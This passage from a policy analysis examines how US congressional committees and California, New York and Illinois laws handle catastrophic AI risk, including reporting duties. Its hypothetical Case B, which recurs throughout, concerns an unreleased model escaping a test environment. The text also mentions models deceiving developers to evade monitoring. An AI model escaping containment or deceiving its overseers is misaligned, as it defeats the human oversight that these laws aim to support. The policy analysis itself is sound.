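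Van Hollen replied with a plan for a joint committee of the House and Senate. The reason given was that AI touches every standing committee in the Senate, as Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*. The plan would also revive the Office of Technology Assessment, an expert body that Congress closed in 1995. Giella describes a ban on recursive self-improvement as part of the plan, but the letter, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Van Hollen AI Plan* (2026), calls only for the joint committee to "urgently examine whether" to prohibit the practice. Van Hollen also wanted developers to be liable for risks from models they never intend to release, which would cover the escaped model in Case B.

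The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, also favours a joint body. Its article *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* bases its case on the danger of automated AI research, which no committee's mandate mentions.

Schumer beat Van Hollen for Senate majority leader on 1 December, and both said they were ready to work together (ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026)). Schumer's office had told Giella that he had been working for months with the Democrats who were about to become committee chairs. The standing committees will therefore probably write the first AI bills of the new Congress, whether or not there is also a select committee.

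Senate Democrats' debate over a select committee on AI was about speed, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026), but a new committee would also take influence away from existing committees. House Democrats have the same problem. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes a plan by Bill Foster and Ted Lieu for a House select committee with subpoena power. The Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was reportedly open to it, but Democrats on committees that already oversee AI might not support it. King's account of Congress predicts this resistance, since members spend years acquiring jurisdiction and a new committee could set precedents in its own favour.

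Standing committees can already investigate, which is a better objection to a special committee than their loss of jurisdiction. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, note that Democrats gain subpoena power in both chambers on 3 January 2027. LaCasse reports that even before then, a Senate subcommittee on disaster management planned to investigate OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face break-in, and its chair, Josh Hawley, had sent the company 16 questions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2025) noted that Cruz, as Commerce chair, wanted the power to issue subpoenas on his own, which the homeland security committee's chair already had. But no standing committee considers the whole subject of AI or has a chair whose main job is to pass a bill about it.

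### What earlier special committees changed

In 2007 the House created the Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming. Speaker Nancy Pelosi wanted faster action than she expected from John Dingell, the chair of Energy and Commerce, who was close to the car industry. Dingell objected that such committees were as useful as "feathers on a fish". The committee had no power to write bills, but Lewallen found that it raised congressional attention to both energy independence and global warming.

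The climate bill that the House passed in 2009 still went through Energy and Commerce, and only after House Democrats had voted to replace Dingell with Henry Waxman as chair. Ed Markey, who chaired the select committee, wrote the bill with Waxman, so the select committee's hearings may have helped prepare it, but the change of chair at Energy and Commerce seems to have mattered more. The bill died in the Senate, and Republicans let the select committee lapse when they took over the House in January 2011.

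Congress had been more ambitious after the attacks of September 2001. In June 2002 the House created a select committee of nine members, chaired by the majority leader, Dick Armey, to handle a single bill establishing the Department of Homeland Security. Twelve other committees had less than three weeks to recommend changes to the parts that concerned them. The select committee then wrote the final version, and the House passed it in July, about a month after the bill was introduced.

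The permanent arrangement that followed was weaker. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission reported that the new department answered to 88 committees and subcommittees, and asked Congress to concentrate oversight. That October the Senate gave homeland security to its governmental affairs committee, but left out the Coast Guard, airport security and most immigration matters. The House made its homeland security committee permanent in 2005, but older committees kept much of their authority. Later counts of committees and subcommittees overseeing the department exceeded 100.

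The 2002 committee could write the bill, and it had the support of the president, the party leaders and a frightened public. The 2007 climate committee had neither advantage, and either could explain why the results differed. Gallego's proposed committee resembles the 2007 one because it would recommend legislation for other committees to take up. It would lead to more hearings on catastrophic risk, but any bill would still depend on the Commerce chairs.

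The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which protected the nuclear industry for two decades, is a discouraging precedent for giving one committee full authority over AI. Van Hollen's joint committee would sit alongside the existing committees, which makes such protection less likely but also makes the committee less powerful.

The temporary legislative committee that the European Parliament added to its rules in 2024 is close to the 2002 model. No party leader in Congress has proposed an equivalent for AI. A bill from such a committee would still need Republican votes in the Senate, where ending a filibuster takes 60 votes and Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold at most 56 seats.

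### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed what Congress has not, laws that oblige AI developers to deal with catastrophic risk.

California's law grew out of the veto of SB 1047 in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics to study the subject, and they reported in June 2025, favouring transparency over detailed rules. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the vetoed bill, revised a narrower one, SB 53, to fit their advice, and Newsom signed it that September. The group's advice contributed to a law within four months, probably because Newsom had asked for it and Wiener had a bill ready to amend.

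California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. The law's definition of catastrophic risk sets thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act followed its wording closely.

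New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended law drops the ban on releasing such models, cuts the fines by 90 percent and takes most of its definitions from California's law.

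| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
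| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Committees that handled the policy | Senate Judiciary; Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection | Senate Internet and Technology; Assembly Science and Technology |

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is similar and takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

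California has since moved in the same direction. LaCasse reports that Newsom signed two more bills in 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations that will assess the risks of new frontier models by 2028, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029. Neither bill requires the "kill switch" that SB 1047 would have required.

The venue theory does not explain these laws well. A committee on privacy and consumer protection and a committee on science and technology produced nearly the same duties, which counts against the theory. The New York legislature wrote something different at first, but the governor brought it into line with California's law. The theory better explains who receives the reports. California already had an agency for emergencies, and New York had one for supervising large financial firms. Each state put the work where it had a suitable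 institution.

### Case B under state law

Suppose the company in Case B, whose unreleased model escaped from a test, is a large developer in California. SB 53 applies even though the company has not sold the model, because the law's duties depend on computing power and revenue. This is an advantage over most of the EU's product rules.

But the company probably does not have to report the escape. SB 53 counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that found a gap in the network without deceiving its developer would not qualify. The federal FRONTIER Act's entry on loss of control has no injury requirement, so that bill would make the same escape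 reportable.

The framework gives the state another way to act. A large developer has to explain how it manages risks from its internal use of models, including the risk that models get around oversight. If the company had promised to isolate its tests and failed to, it could owe a penalty of up to $1 million. That sum would be trivial for a company with billions in revenue, although a public finding might still embarrass it. A company that had made few commitments would also be less exposed to the penalty.

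New York's law will probably give much the same result, since it borrows California's definitions. The version the legislature first passed would have come closer to covering Case B. It counted a model acting autonomously without a user's request as a safety incident, even if no one was injured, as long as the event gave evidence of a greater risk of critical harm.

Illinois's required annual audits could help most, because an auditor may ask how the test environment works before anything gets out, without waiting for the company to classify an event as an incident. Whether they do depends on what the auditors check, and the first audits are more than a year away.

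### Who decides whether states may decide

When Congress preempts state law, it can set a ceiling, which forbids states to go further, or a floor, which lets them add stricter rules. It can also block state laws without putting any federal duty in their place.

The House chose that last option in May 2025. Its Energy and Commerce Committee put a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation into the Republicans' tax and spending bill. Such bills are exempt from the filibuster, but only if their provisions affect the budget, which a ban on state regulation barely does. As chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz therefore rewrote the moratorium as a funding condition. Only states that accepted the moratorium could draw on $500 million for AI infrastructure (The Texas Tribune, 2025).

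Cruz presented a rule about who may regulate AI as a rule about spending, almost entirely so that it could go into a bill that needed only Republican votes. The provision failed because some Republicans also objected. The Texas Tribune describes a rare alliance of Democrats and hardline Republicans against it, and on 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

Cruz continued to pursue preemption. Roll Call reports that one of the five pillars of the framework he published in September 2025 was to "prevent burdensome state AI regulations". Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) contrasts his "light" touch with other senators' plans for new rules. An attempt to add preemption to that year's defence bill also failed.

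President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The order also asked for a legislative proposal to preempt state AI laws, with exceptions for certain subjects such as child safety.

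An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The federal government has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, which is difficult when Congress has passed hardly any on AI. But a lawsuit can make a state reconsider before a court rules. Colorado replaced its discrimination law within weeks of the Justice Department's request to join the case against it, though the governor had long had doubts about the law.

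The Trahan–Obernolte draft of June 2026 offered federal duties for frontier developers in exchange for a three-year block on state AI laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called it the best chance so far of significant federal action but reported that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it. Lieu had already argued for a deal by asking the White House and the industry whether they wanted regulation "coming from 17 states" or from Congress (Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division*).

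A single federal law would spare companies from meeting different reporting deadlines in California and New York, and would leave them fewer venues to watch. Safety groups benefit from having many venues because they can lose in Congress and still win in a state. California's SB 53 itself preempts some local law by stopping the state's cities and counties from writing new rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers.

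Proposals published in November 2026 would let states keep stronger laws, which suggests that the elections had weakened the case for a federal limit on how strict state laws can be. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress, and all three state frontier laws came from legislatures that Democrats controlled. California had already prepared for a federal minimum standard in SB 53, which lets the state's emergency office accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is roughly as strict or stricter.

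A ceiling might cover Case B at least as well, since the FRONTIER Act defines a critical safety incident more broadly than California does. But a state that learned of a new kind of incident could not add it to the list until the block expired, and action on it would again depend on whether one committee chair in Congress was willing to schedule a vote.

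## What the counts show, and other explanations

The AI Act and California's SB 53 are unusual laws, so they may be a poor guide to how legislators normally treat AI. Several research groups have instead counted legislators' votes, the frames politicians use, and the risks mentioned in hundreds of laws, bills and official documents. Nearly all of this work is about the United States.

### Which risks official documents mention

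The largest count draws on AGORA, an archive of AI laws, bills, standards and guidance maintained by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort more than 950 documents from the archive by 24 types of AI risk. According to CSET's summary, which has the same title, they chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. By March 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* covered more than 1,000 documents, most of them American.

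The model was tested on only six documents, and a systematic check of the results was still under way in 2026. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Subdomain* warns that the model tends to mark a document as covering a risk just because it uses governance language. The model also found "governance failure" in a great many documents, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* notes that the model did not interpret the term well enough for the result to be reliable.

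*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) applied the same classifications to 684 federal documents from January 2020 to 20 January 2026. A document scored one if it did not mention a risk, two if it mentioned the risk briefly, and three if it described measures in detail, usually in at least a paragraph. Apart from "governance failure", the most common risks were security flaws in AI systems (332 documents, nearly half), unreliable performance (261) and unsafe haste in a race between developers or countries (251). Only nine documents mentioned the risks of AI agents interacting with each other, and none mentioned the welfare of AI systems.

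Loss of control rarely came up in the documents. The closest category, AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones, appeared in 38 documents, only ten of which described measures in detail. Unfair discrimination, the harm done by the hiring tool in Case A, appeared in 87 documents, 37 of which described measures in detail.

These counts can be compared with the judgments of 272 experts surveyed in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The survey used the Delphi method, with three rounds in which the experts answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and revised their answers. They estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if nobody added new safeguards. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society.

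| Risk | Documents mentioning it, of 684 | Documents with detailed measures | Experts' average estimate of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe haste in a race | 251 | 41 | 16.6% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 | 21.5% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 112 | 48 | 21.0% |
| False or misleading information | 91 | 25 | 12.8% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 | about 17% |
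| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 | 18.0% |

Three times as many documents mention dangerous capabilities as mention AI pursuing its own goals, although the experts' estimates for the two risks are only a few points apart. The venue account may explain the gap: agencies and committees have handled weapons and hacking for decades, but no institution has a history of dealing with software that pursues its own goals. Hung and colleagues likewise observe that risks matching an established regulatory category are mentioned more widely and tend to get more detail.

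But the two categories overlap, and the definition of dangerous capabilities is so broad that more documents would fall under it anyway. The row on weapons may also be wrong, because an appendix swaps the definition of weapons with that of fraud (160 documents). The study also ends before the model escapes and the FRONTIER Act of 2026, so the figure for loss of control would probably be higher today.

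Hung and colleagues made their own comparison by economic sector. They put the experts' rating of a sector's vulnerability to a risk on a scale from 0 to 1, then subtracted the share of documents on that risk that mention the sector. Experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud, a score of 1, but only 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the gap is 0.8. Across all 24 risks, finance and health care had the largest gaps. Meanwhile, 415 documents mention national security and 392 mention public administration, and about two-thirds of each group go into detail.

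The attention to public administration fits Congress's habit of legislating about the government's own use of AI, since a committee can easily instruct an agency it oversees. The gap for finance is harder to interpret because AGORA leaves out general laws, many of which already apply to banks. Hung and colleagues also caution that the score can rank sectors but cannot measure how much regulation is missing.

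### A mention is not a duty

A document can get the top score without requiring any company to act. The 684 documents include bills that died in committee, and each counts as much as a statute in force. The top score requires detailed measures but does not require anyone to enforce them, and the measures may apply to a federal agency instead of a company. Hung and colleagues cite a document that calls for a plan to manage security flaws but sets no criteria for judging the plan.

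Most bills never become law, even in the states, which pass far more than Congress does. VCU RISE, a research institute at Virginia Commonwealth University, counted nearly 900 state AI bills from 2019 to 2024, of which 142 passed.

*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a 2026 forum post, used a scale closer to legal obligation. It scored 21 laws, frameworks and company policies from 0 to 3 on each of 29 risks, and gave a 3 only where the provisions could be enforced. The average was 0.64. Company policies covered the risks from advanced models best, but companies can change those policies themselves. One person scored a selected set of texts, so the exact average doesn't mean much, but the lack of enforcement is consistent with the American bills and orders on frontier models up to 2025.

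### Frames in messages, bills and votes

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, studied how people framed AI between 2017 and 2019 in about 4.9 million public Twitter messages, 1,477 messages from members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. The study used keyword lists to identify an economic frame about innovation, a geopolitical frame about competition with China, and an ethical frame about issues such as bias and rights. Members of Congress used the economic frame in 417 messages, the ethical frame in 413 and the geopolitical frame in 187. The ethical frame was almost absent from their messages at the start of the period but appeared in about half of them by the end.

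Schiff then tested whether the public's attention predicted that of Congress. In weeks when the public posted about AI one standard deviation more than normal, members of Congress posted about it roughly 22% more. The increase was about 20% for the economic frame, while the results for the ethical and geopolitical frames were too weak to distinguish from chance. Schiff warns against concluding that the public's posts caused the increase, because an outside event could have prompted both groups to post more. People who use AI hashtags are also unlikely to be typical of the public.

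None of the three frames was about catastrophe. Members of Congress began to distinguish "near-term" from "existential" risks in 2023, according to *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI* (2023), by IDDP, an institute at George Washington University. Bills in the previous Congress had mostly concerned near-term harms such as discrimination and manipulation, which helps to explain why loss of control is so rare in documents going back to 2020.

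Heonuk Ha's "When AI Meets AI", in the journal *AI and Society*, covers 204 congressional AI bills from 2021 to 2024. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), Ha explains that a program grouped the bills by the words in their summaries. The five topics were innovation, government operations and online content, research and education, data governance, and health care. Democrats sponsored about 70% of the bills and described AI more positively, while Republicans emphasized security and risk more. No topic was about catastrophe, but Ha chose the number of topics and the summaries were only 50 to 100 words, so a small subject could easily have been grouped into a larger one.

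In the same programme, Chinnu Parinandi describes a study of 181 state bills from 2018 to 2022. Human readers sorted the bills into those that protected the public or equal opportunity, such as one stopping software from rejecting job applicants because of their names, and those that mostly promoted economic development. Democrats were more likely to support the consumer protection bills, while support for the rest showed no clear party pattern. States were also less likely to adopt AI laws when unemployment or inflation rose, which neither framing nor jurisdiction would predict.

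*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, looks most closely at legislators themselves. In December 2021 they wrote to all 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states answered. About 65% of respondents wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties, but 67% of Democrats preferred formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. These percentages are rough because only about 2% replied, and legislators interested in AI were probably more likely to do so.

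Jacobson and colleagues also followed four state laws through committee hearings and votes. In Idaho in 2019, a Republican sponsored a bill requiring that software that helps judges decide on bail be shown free of bias. Opponents denied that racial bias was a problem, and the bill only narrowly got out of committee. The sponsor and supporters then argued for transparency instead, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. Colorado's 2021 law on discrimination by insurers' software passed on party lines. A year later, a Colorado law on facial recognition, in which racial discrimination was only one of several concerns, won some votes from people who had opposed the insurance law. Jacobson and colleagues call such tactics "subsystem shopping", or attaching a new issue to whichever existing policy field has the most favorable politics.

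The Idaho bill gained its votes without needing a new committee, which suggests that framing can affect decisions within a venue as well as the choice of venue.

### Has anyone isolated the effect of a frame?

None of these studies separates the effect of framing on AI law from the preferences of the people who chose the frame. A good test would show similar legislators the same duties from the same sponsor under different descriptions, ideally assigned at random. In Idaho, supporters changed their argument, but the bill also lost its requirement to prove that the software was unbiased, so opponents may have voted for it because it was weaker.

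Two members of the same team had earlier run an e-mail experiment with state legislators, published in 2023, but it measured whether legislators engaged with messages about AI, not which committee gets a bill or which duties survive. The counts are also weak evidence that framing decides these outcomes, since a committee may write about security because its members already cared about it when they joined.

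### Party control and the president

If parties decide what a committee produces, its output should change when its majority changes, even though its mandate stays the same. The Senate Commerce Committee's output did change when Ted Cruz replaced Maria Cantwell as chair. In the European Parliament, the same two committees led both the AI Act and the omnibus, and the Parliament had moved to the right in between. But the Commission had already framed the omnibus as relief for business, so either framing or party could explain this case.

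*I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, from the American news site NOTUS, sorted 256 members by their public statements and bills in 2026. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. The sorting was subjective, and an earlier version listed a dozen more Democrats as "critical" until their offices objected. The result is also hard to reconcile with Ha's finding that Democrats' bills described AI more positively. Either the parties have swapped positions since 2024, or the wording of a bill summary doesn't reliably reflect what its sponsor thinks.

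On 14 September 2026, President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and compared it to the investigations and impeachments he had faced. His social network post, quoted by Solender, came days after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned publicly that the companies' products could threaten human survival. He also called AI and data centres the "Greatest Economic Development Engine in History", and said China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI. When a president is opposed, we would expect no frontier bill to pass, whichever committee has it, and none did.

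Trump's actions on cybersecurity and export controls in June nevertheless suggest that he took hackers and foreign rivals seriously but dismissed the danger that AI itself poses. This closely matches the national security frame, though it may equally reflect which advisers reached him and when.

Two other facts weaken party as an explanation. Congress passed no law on frontier models under President Biden either. Democratic legislatures passed the state frontier laws, but Democratic governors in California and New York vetoed or weakened the stricter versions. According to Jacobson and colleagues, Parinandi's article found that one-party control of a state's government does not explain which states adopt AI laws, but Parinandi said in the interview that states under full Democratic control were more inclined to adopt them. The votes of individual legislators are firmer evidence of a party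 effect.

### Lobbying

If lobbying is the explanation, cheap duties should pass and expensive ones should stall, whichever committee handles them. Many cases fit this prediction. The omnibus includes a cheap ban on nudification apps and delays the costlier rules on hiring software. Colorado retreated from a duty to prevent discrimination to a duty to explain decisions.

Industry also plays a large part in supplying the arguments. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) found that participants in the AI hearings held by a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024 overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. The Judiciary Committee handles civil liberties, but that responsibility did not by itself bring in the people whose rights were at stake.

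Some of the text in bills also comes from outside. Tech Policy Press' *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* describes research that compared the wording of bills with model bills. A civil rights group's model was the basis for the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 and shared substantial language with 11 other bills. A model reportedly promoted by Workday, a large human resources company, turned up in seven state bills. Companies such as Workday have an obvious interest in Case A, but the civil rights group's model spread to more bills. Shared wording identifies who drafted a bill but cannot show whether the drafter changed any votes.

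Lobbying explains less where companies lose. For example, a moratorium on state AI laws would have suited much of the industry, but the Senate dropped it. Lobbying may also work through framing, as when a company persuades members of Congress that AI is mainly a race with China. In that case, the effect of the lobbying can't be separated from the effect of the frame.

### Public attention

An alarming event can draw enough attention to an issue that committees act on it faster than usual. If attention explains which risks are regulated, we would expect several committees to act soon after such an event, with little regard to their mandates. The EU's quick ban on nudification apps after the Grok scandal fits this explanation well.

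The September 2026 warnings about human extinction had a weaker effect. Solender reports that several new bipartisan efforts followed within a week, including a plan by the Republican Russell Fry and the Democrat Suhas Subramanyam for an Innovators Caucus that would focus on small AI businesses and begin work on a federal framework. Solender also notes that Congress passed major bipartisan laws on infrastructure and semiconductors after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021, which shows that a crisis can overcome party divisions.

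Procedure seems to explain the difference between the two cases. EU lawmakers could add the ban to a law with a deadline, whereas House leaders were free to wait. Attention also did not create the duties in the US bills, which predated the employees' warnings. When the employees spoke out, the FRONTIER Act was about seven weeks old, and Hawley and Blumenthal's bill on testing advanced AI was a year old. The warnings strengthened the argument for voting on both bills.

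### Uncertainty about catastrophe

Legislators may hesitate simply because nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is. The experts in the Delphi study gave high figures, while forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Much of that gap comes from definitions. A tournament that Saeri and colleagues cite required some 800 million deaths, whereas their own threshold was a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, which Hurricane Katrina exceeded at about $125 billion. Experts in the study also rated only the risks they specialised in, which may have raised the numbers. But real disagreement remains. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while people with strong forecasting records put it at about 0.4%.

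Uncertain legislators would probably ask for information first and impose limits later, whatever committee they sit on. That would explain why California and New York both settled on published frameworks and incident reports, even though their frontier AI bills went through quite different committees. The venue account does not predict this similarity.

Uncertainty does not explain everything, because legislators have sometimes acted before it was resolved. The EU and the US faced much the same uncertainty about modified crops, but only the EU wrote a new law requiring consent before release, so something else, quite possibly the frame, determined who had to prove what. The Delphi experts also thought that ordinary, affordable safeguards would cut the chance of catastrophe from about 21% to 12% for dangerous capabilities and from about 17% to 9% for AI pursuing its own goals. Even if all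 these estimates were halved again, there would still be a reason to act.

Uncertainty is an even weaker reason to ignore escapes like the one in Case B, since two companies have already reported them. The case for requiring companies to report escapes does not depend on any estimate of the risk of human extinction, and the reports would be one of the few ways to improve those estimates.
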